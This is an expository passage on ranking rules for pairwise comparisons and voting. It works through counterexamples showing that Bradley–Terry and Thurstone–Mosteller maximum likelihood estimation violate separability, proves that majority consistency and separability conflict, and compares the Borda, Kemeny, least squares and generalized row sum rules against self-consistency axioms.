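Separability is the strongest of these conditions on a ranking. Any rule that satisfies it also satisfies consistency for rankings, because two rankings that order every pair the same way are the same ranking.

Maximum likelihood estimation is consistent for utilities, whatever F is, because utilities that maximise the log-likelihood of each of two datasets also maximise the sum, which is the log-likelihood of the merged dataset. Two real datasets hardly ever give exactly the same estimates, but large ones give similar estimates if the same utilities generated both.

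For methods that estimate a ranking directly, Conitzer and Sandholm used the same argument in reverse to prove that some common voting rules are not maximum likelihood estimators under any model with independent, identically distributed votes. For each of these rules, they found two elections that have the same outcome separately but a different one when their votes are merged. According to *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025), later work showed that the rules that are maximum likelihood estimators of a ranking under such a model are exactly the "simple ranking scoring functions". Under such a rule, each vote gives every possible ranking some number of points, and the ranking with the most points wins. The Kemeny rule is one of them, because the number of comparisons a ranking contradicts in the merged data is the sum of the numbers it contradicts in the two parts.

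A ranking read off fitted utilities need not survive merging, because two datasets can give the same ranking with very different utilities.

### Both parts put a above c, but the merged data do not

Noothigattu and colleagues give this example.

| Pair | Set 1 | Set 2 | Merged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a against c | 6 : 4 | 6 : 4 | 12 : 8 |
| c against b | 100 : 1 | none | 100 : 1 |
| b against a | none | 100 : 1 | 100 : 1 |

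These are the fitted utilities, with a's fixed at 0.

| Model and alternative | Set 1 | Set 2 | Merged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thurstone–Mosteller, b | −2.58 | 2.33 | 0.99 |
| Thurstone–Mosteller, c | −0.25 | −0.25 | 1.97 |
| Bradley–Terry, b | −5.01 | 4.61 | 1.95 |
| Bradley–Terry, c | −0.41 | −0.41 | 3.90 |

Both models put a above c on each set and c far above a on the merged data.

The model can match every observed share exactly in each set on its own. Set 1, for example, has results for only two pairs, so the model can place a slightly above c and b far below c. In the merged data, the three pairs form a loop. A Bradley–Terry model would have to put c about 9.2 above a to match the two lopsided results, but 0.41 below a to match the 12:8 result.

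The compromise follows from the rule that expected wins equal actual wins. Alternative b won 101 of its 202 comparisons, which places it exactly midway between a and c. If g is the distance from b to each of them and z = e^g, then a's 13 wins give

20/(1 + z²) + 101/(1 + z) = 13.

The solution is z ≈ 7.01, so g ≈ 1.95. The fitted model predicts that a beats c 2% of the time, although a won 60% of their comparisons.

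Requiring a to score at least as high as c would make the fit much worse. Because the log-likelihood is concave, the best fit under this requirement gives a and c equal scores. Since b won half of its comparisons, b must then have the same score. This fit has a log-likelihood of −153.9, compared with −78.0 for the unrestricted fit.

This reversal cannot happen with only two alternatives, because the fit matches the observed share of wins and the merged share lies between the two original shares. With three alternatives there are two gaps to estimate, and the merged estimate of a gap can lie outside the range of the separate estimates. In this example, the estimate for c is just below the estimate for a in each dataset, but well above it in the merged data.

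### The general theorem

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood estimation violates separability whenever F is strictly increasing, strictly log-concave and differentiable. These conditions cover both the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone–Mosteller models.

The proof resembles the one for pairwise majority consistency. It uses the merged data above, except that a and c split their 20 comparisons evenly. b's record against a is now the mirror image of its record against c, so the same reflection argument puts b at the midpoint between a and c. c must be strictly above a, because if it were level with a or below it, stretching the arrangement to move c up relative to a would improve the fit to the two 100:1 results by more than any loss of fit to the even result.

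Suppose we shift a fraction of a win from c to a in each of the two sets. The fit to each set alone then ranks a above c, because it matches the share of wins on that pair. As before, c stays above a in the merged data by continuity if the fraction is small enough. Scaling up the counts makes them whole numbers.

Noothigattu and colleagues say in their response to reviewers, published by NeurIPS, that the counterexample extends easily to more than three alternatives. One way is to add an alternative d to each dataset and compare it only with a, so that each wins once against the other. The fit then gives d the same utility as a and leaves all other estimates unchanged.

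### Even a shared ranking can change

In the example above, the two sets agree that a is better than c but disagree completely about b. Even when two sets agree on the whole ranking, merging them can change it, as the following data show.

| Pair | Set 1 | Set 2 | Merged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a against b | 6 : 5 | 6 : 5 | 12 : 10 |
| b against c | 90 : 10 | none | 90 : 10 |
| a against c | none | 60 : 40 | 60 : 40 |

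Bradley–Terry ranks a first, b second and c third on each dataset. On the merged data it gives utilities of about 1.66 for b, 0.67 for a and 0 for c, so b moves into first place. Thurstone–Mosteller also moves b ahead of a.

In set 1 only b is compared with c, and in set 2 only a is, so neither set alone shows which of the two does better against c. In the merged data, b won 90% of its comparisons with c, while a won 60%. These 200 results outweigh a's narrow lead of 12 to 10 in the direct comparisons with b.

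Conitzer and Sandholm liken such reversals in voting to Simpson's paradox, in which a treatment seems to help in each of two groups of patients but to do harm when the groups are combined. This can happen when one treatment went mostly to patients who were likely to recover anyway. In the table, the strength of c corresponds to the patients' condition. The fitted score of c is 2.20 below that of b in set 1, but only 0.22 below it in set 2. So b was compared with c where c was weak, while a was compared with c where c was strong.

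Bradley–Terry uses maximum likelihood to estimate utilities, then ranks the alternatives by those utilities. A rule that estimates a ranking directly by maximum likelihood must be consistent for rankings, and this example shows that Bradley–Terry isn't. Its ranking is therefore not the most likely one under any model in which the ranking alone determines the chance of each result.

### When both datasets compare the same pairs

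Both reversals depend on the two datasets having compared different pairs. On equal-count data, Bradley–Terry is separable whenever the estimates exist, because it then ranks alternatives by their win totals, a result that *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* calls familiar. Suppose one dataset has m comparisons for every pair and the other has k. The merged dataset has m + k for every pair, so it also has equal counts, and each alternative's win total is the sum of its totals in the two datasets. If a has more wins than c in both datasets, it also has more in the merged one, so Bradley–Terry still ranks it higher.

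With three alternatives, it is enough that the two datasets have the same number of comparisons for each pair, even if that number differs between pairs. If a is above c in a Bradley–Terry fit, a's expected wins over c exceed half of their comparisons. Since expected wins equal actual wins overall, it follows that

(w(a) − m(a, c)/2) / m(a, b) > F(u(a) − u(b)) > F(u(c) − u(b)) > (w(c) − m(a, c)/2) / m(b, c).

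If c is above a, all the inequalities reverse, so we can find the order of a and c by comparing the first expression with the last. When two datasets have the same comparison counts, each expression for the merged data is the average of its values for the two datasets. So if a and c are in the same order in both datasets, they stay in that order in the merged data.

With four alternatives this guarantee disappears. Suppose both datasets have 20 comparisons for each of three pairs and none for the others.

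| Pair | Set 1 | Set 2 | Merged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a against b | 18 : 2 | 4 : 16 | 22 : 18 |
| b against c | 4 : 16 | 18 : 2 | 22 : 18 |
| c against d | 7 : 13 | 7 : 13 | 14 : 26 |

Since the pairs form a chain without a loop, Bradley–Terry matches every share exactly, and the fitted odds that a beats d are the product of the odds along the chain. In each set the product is 9 × 1/4 × 7/13, or about 1.21, which puts a above d. In the merged data it is 11/9 × 11/9 × 7/13, or about 0.80, which puts d above a. Adding counts averages the shares, but the utilities depend on the logarithms of the odds, and a 90% share is much further from 50% on that scale than an 80% share. *On the additivity of preference aggregation methods* (Csató, 2015) proves that the least squares method, whose ratings are linear in the results, keeps a shared order whenever the comparison counts match across the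 datasets.

### Thurstone–Mosteller fails even with equal counts

The argument from win totals doesn't work for other models because, as Hamilton and colleagues explain, Bradley–Terry is the only model in which the totals contain all the information about the utilities. Thurstone–Mosteller can violate separability even if every pair has 100 comparisons in both datasets.

| Pair | Set 1 | Set 2 | Merged |
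| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a against b | 40 : 60 | 40 : 60 | 80 : 120 |
| a against c | 98 : 2 | 20 : 80 | 118 : 82 |
| b against c | 80 : 20 | 2 : 98 | 82 : 118 |

Set 1 is the earlier example in which Thurstone–Mosteller and Bradley–Terry rank different alternatives first. Set 2 reverses every result in Set 1 and swaps the names a and b. Thurstone–Mosteller puts a about 0.02 above b on each set, but about 0.02 below b on the merged data.

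In both sets, a has 20 fewer wins than b in their direct comparisons and 18 more wins than b against c. In set 1, c is far below the other two, and in set 2 it is far above them. The comparisons with c are therefore lopsided in both sets, and Thurstone–Mosteller gives extra weight to unexpected wins in them, which is enough to put a ahead of b. In the merged data, c is about level with a and b, so all results have nearly the same weight. b's larger lead in the direct comparisons then outweighs a's extra wins against c, and b ranks ahead. Bradley–Terry weights all results equally and ranks b above a in both sets and in the merged data.

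These margins are tiny, and failures of this kind seem to be uncommon. Noothigattu and colleagues found a 1.5% failure rate for Thurstone–Mosteller in random pairs of datasets with three alternatives and equal comparison counts. The rate rises with the number of alternatives, because more pairs can then change order. The rate would be zero for Bradley–Terry. But the sampling leaves out uneven comparison counts, which caused the much larger reversals described earlier. The 1.5% rate is therefore weak evidence about what happens when, for instance, two organisations merge data they collected with different lists of questions.

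### Is the failure a fault?

Noothigattu and colleagues find the behaviour in their example "perfectly sensible". In their view, each set shows only a weak tendency to rank a above c, which the fit can match without a tradeoff. The merged data show a strong consensus for the order c, b, a, and a narrow 12:8 majority isn't enough reason to override it.

Whether this is convincing depends on why the sets differ. Suppose the same people answered both sets of questions, and the sets differ only in which pairs they contain. The majorities in the merged data then form a cycle, in which c beats b, b beats a and a beats c. Any ranking must contradict at least one of these majorities, and a's 12:8 win over c is by far the weakest. The Kemeny rule also ranks c above a on the merged data, because the ranking c, b, a contradicts 14 comparisons, while every ranking with a above c contradicts at least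 109. Kemeny puts a above c on each separate set, so it violates separability here too, despite being consistent for rankings.

Now suppose the sets come from two groups of people with different opinions. In the fit to set 1, the first group ranks the alternatives a, c, b and strongly dislikes b. In the fit to set 2, the second group ranks them b, a, c and strongly favours b. Neither group holds the order c, b, a, which appears only because the first group compared b with c and the second compared b with a. If both groups had compared all pairs equally often, and each had answered as its own Bradley–Terry fit predicts, their opinions about b would have roughly cancelled out. The merged fit would then have ranked a first and c last. On this reading, the "consensus" results from which group compared which pairs, and the violation is a real fault.

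In the example with a shared ranking, too, the choice of questions alone decides whether a or b comes first, with opinions unchanged. Suppose the group behind set 1 had compared a with c, and the group behind set 2 had compared b with c. According to their separate fits, a would have won about 92% of its comparisons with c, and b about 56%, so the merged fit would have put a well above b.

The win counts can't always distinguish these explanations, but they can show that something is wrong. If one set of utilities had generated all the data, both datasets would give roughly the same estimates once they were large enough, and merging them would change little. In the example with a shared ranking, fitting the two datasets separately raises the log-likelihood by about 6.0 over a single fit. By the usual large-sample approximation, a gain at least this large would occur only about 1 time in 400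 if the utilities were the same in both. Anyone who merges data from different sources can run this check, and can also ask every source to compare the same pairs.

Switching to a separable rule is less attractive. In their NeurIPS response, Noothigattu and colleagues mention ranking alternatives by wins minus losses, which is separable because both counts add up when datasets are merged. On set 1 of their example, this rule gives c a score of 97 and gives a only 2. It ranks c first because c beat b a hundred times, although a was never compared with b and won six of its ten comparisons with c. Noothigattu and colleagues consider this ranking wrong and think random utility models are more suitable for their intended applications. There are few other separable rules, since results by John Smith, Peyton Young and Roger Myerson show that only rules that add up points in much the same way satisfy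 the axiom.

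## Why majority consistency and separability conflict

Maximum likelihood estimation violates both pairwise majority consistency and separability, and no other rule satisfies both. Nine voters and three alternatives are enough to prove that the two axioms conflict.

### A proof with nine ballots

Group C has six voters. Two rank the alternatives x, y, z, two rank them y, z, x, and two rank them z, x, y. Group D has three voters. Two rank them y, x, z, and one ranks them x, y, z. Each ballot counts as three comparisons.

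| Pair | C | D | Merged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x against y | 4 : 2 | 1 : 2 | 5 : 4 |
| y against z | 4 : 2 | 3 : 0 | 7 : 2 |
| z against x | 4 : 2 | 0 : 3 | 4 : 5 |

In C, x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each by a margin of 2. No ranking agrees with all three results, so any ranking the rule returns fails to put some winner above the alternative it beat. Suppose x is not above y. (For either of the other two pairs, the same proof works after renaming the alternatives in D.) The majority ranking in D is y, x, z, so a majority-consistent rule puts y above x there. Separability then requires y above x in the merged data. But the majority ranking of the merged data is x, y, z, so majority consistency requires x above y.

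If the rule ties x and y on C, this proof needs a form of separability that covers ties, under which a rule that ranks y above x on one dataset and ties them on the other must rank y above x on the merged data. The definition in Noothigattu et al. applies only when the rule ranks y strictly above x on both datasets. Splitting the six voters of C into two groups of three shows that the two axioms conflict under this definition too.

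- Two voters with x, y, z and one with y, z, x. The majority ranking is x, y, z.
- Two voters with z, x, y and one with y, z, x. The majority ranking is z, x, y.

Both groups put x above y, so separability requires x above y in C. Splitting the same six voters in two other ways shows that y must be above z and z above x. No ranking can meet all three requirements, even with ties.

Both proofs assume that a majority-consistent rule returns the majority ranking itself. Noothigattu and colleagues require only that no alternative rank above one that beat it, so a rule that always ties all alternatives would satisfy both of their axioms.

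Majority consistency and separability conflict only because majorities can form cycles. If x beats y in two datasets, it also beats y in their sum, so ranking by majority is separable as long as the majorities in both datasets and in their sum form rankings.

### Rules that only pick a winner

A rule that only has to elect a winner faces the same conflict. Young and Levenglick (1977) prove in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle* that no such rule satisfies both the Condorcet criterion and separability for winners, which requires a merged group to elect exactly the winners that its two parts share, if there are any.

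Groups C and D also prove this version. The rule must elect somebody in C, so suppose it elects y, perhaps in a tie. In D, y beats both rivals and wins alone. The rule must then elect y alone in the merged group, but x beats both rivals there.

Young and Levenglick's proof is more general, because it starts from any dataset in which every alternative loses to some other. They add ballots that put the elected alternative narrowly ahead of one that beat it, with both far ahead of the rest. With suitable numbers, the added voters on their own elect the same alternative, but the merged group has to elect the one that beat it. The conflict therefore arises as soon as the rule gives an answer on a single dataset of this kind, so a designer can't avoid it by treating particular cycles specially.

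### Separable rules add up points

A *positional scoring rule* gives an alternative a fixed number of points for each position on a ballot and ranks alternatives by their totals. Examples include the Borda rule and plurality voting, which gives one point for first place and none for any other. Positional scoring rules are essentially the only separable rules for ranked ballots that treat all voters alike and all alternatives alike. John Smith (1973) proved this for rules that return a ranking, and Peyton Young (1975) proved it for rules that choose winners. The word "essentially" allows for ties, since a second scoring rule can break the ties of the first without destroying separability.

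No positional scoring rule satisfies pairwise majority consistency. Noothigattu and colleagues credit this result to Hervé Moulin's 1983 textbook *The Strategy of Social Choice*. It follows from the nine ballots above. Suppose first, second and third place are worth s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ s₃ points. In C, every alternative appears twice in each position, so all three have the same total. In D, y has two first places and one second place, while x has one first place and two second places. On the merged data, y therefore leads x by s₁ − s₂, which is never negative, although the majority ranking is x, y, z. Adding more alternatives at the bottom of every ballot, in the same order, extends the proof to any number of alternatives.

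Young had singled out the Borda rule in 1974, using separability for winners, equal treatment of alternatives and two further conditions. If there is only one voter, that voter's favourite wins, and if every pair of alternatives is tied, all alternatives tie. The second of these fixes the spacing of the points given to each position. Suppose one ballot ranks x, y, z and another ranks z, y, x, and the positions are worth 1, s and 0 points. Every pair is tied, so all three totals must be equal. Alternatives x and z get 1 point each and y gets 2s, so s must be 1/2, which gives the even spacing of the Borda rule.

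These theorems assume that votes are rankings, whereas a dataset of pairwise comparisons may contain no complete ballots at all. Myerson (1995), in *Axiomatic derivation of scoring rules without the ordering assumption*, removed this restriction. He allowed any finite set of possible votes and imposed three axioms:

- The rule is separable for winners.
- It treats all alternatives alike.
- If one group of voters is copied often enough, adding a fixed second group can at most break ties among the first group's winners.

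Any such rule assigns each possible vote some number of points for each alternative and elects whichever has the highest total.

This can be applied to pairwise data by treating each comparison as a vote. If a beat b, equal treatment leaves only three numbers to choose: the points for a, for b, and for each alternative that was not involved. Only differences matter, so the last can be zero. The score of an alternative is then

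p · (number of wins) − q · (number of losses)

for some constants p and q. On equal-count data every alternative has the same number of comparisons, so wins determine losses and the score depends on wins alone. Unless the constants make it reward losing or ignore the data, the rule elects the Borda winner. So among rules that meet Myerson's axioms, Borda is the only sensible one for equal-count comparisons.

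Myerson also gives a reason to care about separability that doesn't involve merging datasets. If a change in some voters' ballots helps y against x in one election, he requires that the same change never help x against y in another. This condition is equivalent to separability for winners if all alternatives tie when nobody votes. The Copeland and Kemeny rules violate it. If only the three voters in D vote, y wins. If only the six voters in C vote, all three alternatives tie. But when both groups vote, x wins, although two of D's three voters prefer y to x. If ties are broken at random, they would have done better not to vote, because each alternative, including their favourite, would then have had an equal chance of winning.

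 This holds for the two who prefer y if their utility for x is less than halfway from z's to y's.

### How the Kemeny rule seems to escape

In the same paper, Young and Levenglick prove that the Kemeny rule is the only rule that treats all alternatives alike, follows majorities and is "consistent". This is compatible with the conflict described above because their consistency condition concerns whole rankings, and the rule may return several of them. The condition applies only when the sets of rankings returned for two datasets overlap, in which case the rule must return exactly the rankings that the sets share when the data are merged.

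This is the number of comparisons that each ranking contradicts in the example.

| Ranking | C | D | Merged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x, y, z | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| y, x, z | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| y, z, x | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| x, z, y | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| z, x, y | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| z, y, x | 10 | 7 | 17 |

The Kemeny rule returns three tied rankings on C, and on D it returns only y, x, z, which is not one of the three. Because the two outputs have no ranking in common, separability allows the rule to return x, y, z for the merged data, as majority consistency requires.

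Separability doesn't allow this freedom, because it concerns only the order of x and y. Two of the three rankings for C put x above y and one puts y above x. Treating this as a tie leads to the contradiction in the first proof. Picking one of the three rankings doesn't help either, since the proofs cover every rule that returns a single ranking.

Young and Levenglick also use an unusual majority condition. No returned ranking may place an alternative directly above one that beat it, and if two neighbours in a returned ranking are tied, the rule must also return the ranking with the two swapped. This implies pairwise majority consistency, because any ranking other than the majority ranking has a loser directly above an alternative that beat it. The Kemeny rule meets the condition because swapping two neighbours affects no other pair, so if the lower one beat the upper one, the swap reduces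 the number of contradicted comparisons.

The proof that no other rule is possible starts by showing that only margins matter. If datasets A and B have the same margins and dataset C has the opposite margins, merging C with either A or B leaves every pair tied, so the rule must return all rankings. By consistency, merging all three must then give the same result as A alone and the same result as B alone, so the results for A and B are the same.

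Consistency also implies that the tables of margins for which the rule returns a given ranking form a convex set, so flat boundaries separate the sets for different rankings. Young and Levenglick show that the boundary between two neighbouring rankings depends only on the pairs that the rankings order differently, and that all these pairs have equal weight. This leaves only the Kemeny rule, its reverse and the rule that always returns every ranking. The last two don't follow majorities.

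The theorem also settles a question that John Kemeny left open. He measured the distance between two rankings by counting the pairs they order differently, but did not decide whether to minimise the sum of the distances to the voters' rankings or the sum of their squares. Minimising the sum of distances gives the rule described here, while minimising the sum of squares can override a majority winner.

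### Verdicts on Borda, Copeland and Kemeny

These are the results for equal-count data when the rule may return any ranking.

| Axiom | Borda | Copeland | Kemeny |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pareto efficiency | yes | yes | yes |
| Monotonicity | yes | yes | weak version only |
| Pairwise majority consistency | no | yes | yes |
| Separability | yes | no | no |

Borda is separable because merging datasets adds their win totals. It violates majority consistency on the nine ballots, where y has 11 wins, x has 10 and z has 6.

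Copeland and Kemeny return the majority ranking whenever there is one, but neither is separable. Both rules put x above y on each half of C. On C as a whole, Copeland ties all three alternatives, and one of the rankings Kemeny returns puts y above x.

Under Copeland, an added win of a over b can only improve a's result against b, so a's score never falls, b's never rises and no other score changes. Under Kemeny, the added win counts against every ranking with b above a and against no other. If all the returned rankings had a above b, the rule still returns exactly those. However, a can fall below a third alternative. Suppose there are seven alternatives with ten comparisons per pair, and all pairs split 5:5 except the following, which are 6:4:

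- b beats a.
- b beats d, and d beats a and c.
- c beats e, and e beats a and b.
- a and c beat f, and f beats b.
- a and b beat g, and g beats c.

A ranking with the order b, a, c or c, a, b must contradict at least two of the majorities involving d, e, f and g, while a ranking with any other order of a, b and c must contradict at least three. At first b beats a, so every Kemeny ranking has the order b, a, c. After four more wins of a over b, a beats b by 8 to 6, and every Kemeny ranking has the order c, a, b. The added wins therefore move a from above c to below it.

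### Whether the size of a majority counts

In the merged data, x beat both y and z, but only by 5 to 4, while y beat z by 7 to 2. Majority consistency requires the rule to ignore the size of these margins whenever the majorities form a ranking. A separable rule of the kind Myerson describes has to add the margins up, so y's large win over z can outweigh its narrow loss to x.

*Bivariate Scoring Rules* (Lederer, 2024) describes a family of rules that includes both Kemeny and Borda. For every pair of alternatives, each voter gives points to the order in which they rank the two, and the rule returns the rankings whose pairwise orders have the most points in total. Under Kemeny, a voter gives one point for each pair, while under Borda the number of points is the difference between the two alternatives' positions on the ballot.

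Five of the nine voters prefer x to y, each by one place. The other four prefer y to x, two by one place and two by two places. Counting voters favours x by 5 to 4, and counting places favours y by 6 to 5. Lederer interprets the places as strength of preference, although the two-place gaps exist only because two voters rank z between y and x.

The Copeland rule's output depends only on which alternative won each pair, so it is a *majority-only rule*, which Ge and colleagues call a C1 rule. Kemeny uses margins, but they affect the result only when the majorities don't form a ranking. When every pair is compared equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit gives the same ranking as Borda, so using it means letting large majorities outweigh small ones.

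## Ranking from uneven and incomplete comparisons

Counting wins is a fair way to rank alternatives that have all faced the same opponents, but it is less fair when some faced weaker ones. In a Swiss-system chess tournament, each round pairs players with similar scores, so players face different opponents. Csató (2018), in *An impossibility theorem for paired comparisons*, points out that players with weaker opponents can score the same number of points more easily.

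Missing comparisons are not a problem by themselves. A Bradley–Terry fit ranks a and b by their win totals if each remaining alternative has been compared with a as often as with b, even if most have been compared with neither. The reason is the same as for equal-count data. The problem arises only when a and b have faced different opponents, or the same opponents a different number of times.

### Five rules on one small dataset

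Four players have each played two games. Player d beat c, and the other three games (a against b, b against c, and a against d) were draws. Counting a draw as half a win, d has 1.5 wins, a and b have 1 each, and c has 0.5. Both a and b drew twice, but a drew with d, who won a game, while b drew with c, who lost one.

The *row sum* s(a) of an alternative a is its number of wins w(a) minus its number of losses. It doesn't depend on which opponents the alternative faced.

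*Least squares*, which goes back to Thurstone, treats a win as a measured gap of 1, a draw as a gap of 0 and a loss as a gap of −1. It chooses ratings q that minimise the sum of squared differences between measured and fitted gaps. At the minimum, every alternative a satisfies

Σ m(a, y) · (q(a) − q(y)) = s(a),

with the sum running over its opponents y. Dividing by a's number of comparisons shows that a's rating is its average result plus the average rating of its opponents.

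*Generalized row sum*, due to Pavel Chebotarev, lies between these two rules. For k alternatives, with at most M comparisons on any pair, its ratings x satisfy

x(a) = (1 + εMk) · s(a) + ε · Σ m(a, y) · (x(y) − x(a)).

The parameter ε > 0 sets how strongly the opponents' ratings count. The ratings tend to the row sums as ε tends to 0, and become proportional to the least squares ratings as ε grows without limit.

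*Fair bets* only gives credit for wins. Imagine that whoever loses to another player pays the winner a stake, and that each player has a fixed stake f. The rule finds stakes at which everybody breaks even:

f(a) · (losses of a) = Σ n(a, y) · f(y).

A higher stake means a higher rank, so beating a strong player earns more than beating a weak one.

The fifth rule is the Bradley–Terry MLE. These are the results for the four players, with ε = 1/2 and utilities that average zero.

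| Rule | a | b | c | d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Row sum | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Generalized row sum | 0.25 | −0.25 | −1.25 | 1.25 |
| Least squares | 0.125 | −0.125 | −0.375 | 0.375 |
| Fair bets | 5/16 | 3/16 | 1/16 | 7/16 |
| Bradley–Terry | 0.30 | −0.30 | −0.89 | 0.89 |

Row sum ties a and b, but the other four rules rank a higher because of its stronger opponent. Generalized row sum does so for every positive ε, since it rates a at ε/(1 + 2ε) and b at −ε/(1 + 2ε).

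The rules also differ in the data they need. Csató (2014), in *Methodological and applicational issues of paired comparison based ranking*, notes that row sum and generalized row sum work on every dataset, and that least squares gives a unique answer when the comparison graph is connected. Fair bets needs a strongly connected graph, and so does Bradley–Terry without a penalty term.

### Self-consistency

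*Self-consistency*, an axiom due to Chebotarev and Elena Shamis, specifies how a ranking must account for the strength of opponents. Suppose a and b have the same number of comparisons, and a's can be matched one-to-one with b's so that in each pair a's result is at least as good and a's opponent ranks at least as high. Then a must not rank below b. If any of a's results is strictly better, or any of its opponents ranks strictly higher, a must rank above b. The axiom is called self-consistency because the rule's own ranking determines which opponents are stronger.

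Bradley–Terry satisfies the axiom whenever the MLE exists. Suppose a's comparisons match b's in this way, but the fit gives a the lower utility. In every matched pair, a then has a smaller chance of winning than b, because a is weaker and its opponent is at least as strong. So a has fewer expected wins than b. Expected and actual wins are equal at the MLE, so a also has fewer actual wins, which contradicts the assumption that each of its results was at least as good as b's. Equal utilities lead to a similar contradiction if any of a's results or opponents is strictly better. The argument also works for least squares and generalized row sum, with rating gaps in place of probabilities.

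Row sum fails in the four-player example because it ties a and b. Fair bets passes there but fails elsewhere, because it counts every loss equally, regardless of the opponent's strength. Two players with identical wins and the same number of losses get the same stake, even if one lost only to strong players and the other only to weak ones.

Self-consistency is weaker than it sounds. It doesn't constrain the ranking of alternatives with different numbers of comparisons, and even when all the numbers are equal it can allow a very strange ranking. Csató gives an example with six players, a, b, c, d, e and f, arranged in that order in a ring, where each meets only their two neighbours. Player a beat f, c beat d, and the other four games were draws. Least squares ties a, b and c above d, e and f, which is sensible. But self-consistency also permits a ranking with e first, d and f tied next, then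 a and c tied, and b last. Both losers, d and f, rank above the players who beat them. Their draws with e count as strong results because e is first, and e is first because it drew with d and f. A rule therefore needs some justification beyond self-consistency.

### Extra wins and extra losses

Chebotarev and Shamis extend the axiom to *self-consistent monotonicity* in *From Incomplete Preferences to Ranking via Optimization*, so that it applies to alternatives with different numbers of comparisons. We may set aside some of a's wins and some of b's losses before matching the remaining comparisons. If the matching favours a or is even, a must not rank below b. If we also set anything aside, or any match is strictly better for a, a must rank above b.

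In their example, one voter prefers b and c to d, and another prefers a to c. Nobody compares the other pairs. The axiom allows only the ranking a, b, c, d. Alternatives b and c both beat d, but c also lost to a, so b must rank above c. Alternative d lost twice and won nothing, so it comes last. Both a and b have one win, but a beat c and b beat d, and c ranks above d, so a must rank above b.

The Kemeny rule returns three rankings here, (a, b, c, d), (b, a, c, d) and (a, c, b, d), because none of them contradicts any comparison. Two of them break the axiom. Kemeny's criterion depends on which alternative of each compared pair ranks higher but not on how far apart they are, and Chebotarev and Shamis prove that every rule with this feature breaks the axiom once there are three alternatives. A rule that never returns ties fails even plain self-consistency, which requires a tie when three alternatives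 beat each other in a cycle. One could reply that Kemeny's three rankings are meant to be read together, to show what the data leave open. Chebotarev and Shamis answer that people usually have to make one decision, which should make sense without reference to the ones they rejected. That is a good reply when somebody needs a single ranking, but a user who only wants to know what the data rule out may prefer all three.

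Least squares also fails on this example. Ratings of 2 for a, 1 for b and c, and 0 for d fit all three results exactly, so c's extra loss does not lower its rating. Worse, if a now beats d as well, a's lead over d shrinks from 2 to 4/3, because least squares treats the new win as a gap of only 1. The added win hurts a, which violates even the weak version of monotonicity.

Generalized row sum avoids this if ε is small enough. Its formula gives each comparison a contribution to a's rating that depends on the result and on the opponent's rating. Chebotarev called ε reasonable if a win can never contribute a negative amount or a loss a positive one, and showed that this means

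ε ≤ 1/(M(k − 2)).

Chebotarev and Shamis prove that generalized row sum satisfies self-consistency for every positive ε and self-consistent monotonicity for every positive ε up to this bound. In the example, the bound is 1/2. With ε = 1/2, a's lead over d grows from about 4.7 to 5.2 when a beats d.

Bradley–Terry needs no such bound. It never predicts a win with certainty, so each extra win leaves *a* with more wins than predicted, and each extra loss leaves *b* with fewer. The matched comparisons must offset both differences for expected wins to equal actual wins, which is possible only if *a* ranks above *b*.

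Csató and Lajos Rónyai found a more striking failure of least squares. In their example, the first of eight players beat the second and the three weakest. The second beat three middling players, each of whom beat all three of the weakest. Each player played four games, and no result contradicts this hierarchy. Yet least squares rates the second player at 13/16 and the first at 11/16, although the first won every game, including the one between them. This happens because least squares treats each win as a rating gap of 1, which understates the difference between the first player and the three weakest.

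In large, sparse datasets, keeping ε within the bound limits how much the rule can adjust for the strength of opponents. In a Swiss tournament with 100 players and nine rounds, where nobody meets the same opponent twice, the bound is 1/98. Solving the formula for x(a) then gives the average rating of a's opponents a weight of 9/107, or about 8%, compared with 100% under least squares. The ranking will usually stay close to the row sum order, which the rule was supposed to correct. Csató reports the same concern from González-Díaz, Hendrickx and Lohmann, whose study of ranking methods is discussed below.

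### Comparisons between other alternatives

*Independence of irrelevant matches* requires that the order of a and b not depend on comparisons that involve neither of them. Row sum satisfies this axiom. It has some appeal, since in a tournament it would prevent a game between c and d from deciding whether a or b wins the prize. But Csató proves that no rule satisfies both this axiom and self-consistency.

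The four players from the first example are enough for the proof. Players a and c both met b and d. They both drew with b, but a drew with d while c lost to d, so self-consistency puts a above c. Players b and d both met a and c. They both drew with a, but d beat c while b only drew with c, so d is above b.

Now suppose b ranks at least as high as a. Since d ranks above b and a ranks above c, d must also rank above c. Item a drew with b and d, while b drew with a and c. The opponents of a are therefore stronger, because b ranks at least as high as a and d ranks above c. Self-consistency then puts a above b, which contradicts the supposition, so a must rank above b.

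If c had beaten d instead, the same argument with the names exchanged would put b above a. The two datasets differ only in the game between c and d. Under independence of irrelevant matches, that game cannot affect the relative ranking of a and b, so no rule satisfies both axioms.

The example also shows that independence of irrelevant matches is the axiom to give up. The game between c and d is the only evidence about whose draws were harder to get, so it is relevant to ranking a and b. González-Díaz and colleagues call the axiom "a property one would rather not have" when players have different opponents, and Csató treats his theorem as a mathematical justification for that remark.

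The two axioms can conflict even when every player has played the same number of games, no pair has met twice, and each result is a plain win, draw or loss, as in the example. Two other restrictions remove the conflict. With at most three alternatives, the independence axiom imposes no constraint, because every comparison involves a or b. On equal-count data, least squares and generalized row sum give the same order as row sum, and all three rules satisfy both axioms.

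Another option is to weaken the axioms. Csató considers groups whose members have all met each outsider equally often. Results among the outsiders should not affect the order within such a group, since its members have faced the same outside opponents, and results within the group should not affect the order of the outsiders. Least squares and generalized row sum satisfy both conditions as well as self-consistency. Self-consistency can instead be weakened so that equal results against stronger opponents need not lead to a strictly higher rank. Row sum then satisfies it, but the weaker axiom no longer ensures that rankings account for the strength of opponents, which was its purpose.

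### Merging datasets with different opponents

Csató proves that a rule satisfies independence of irrelevant matches if it treats all alternatives alike, ties them all when every pair is tied, and satisfies the stricter form of separability that also covers ties.

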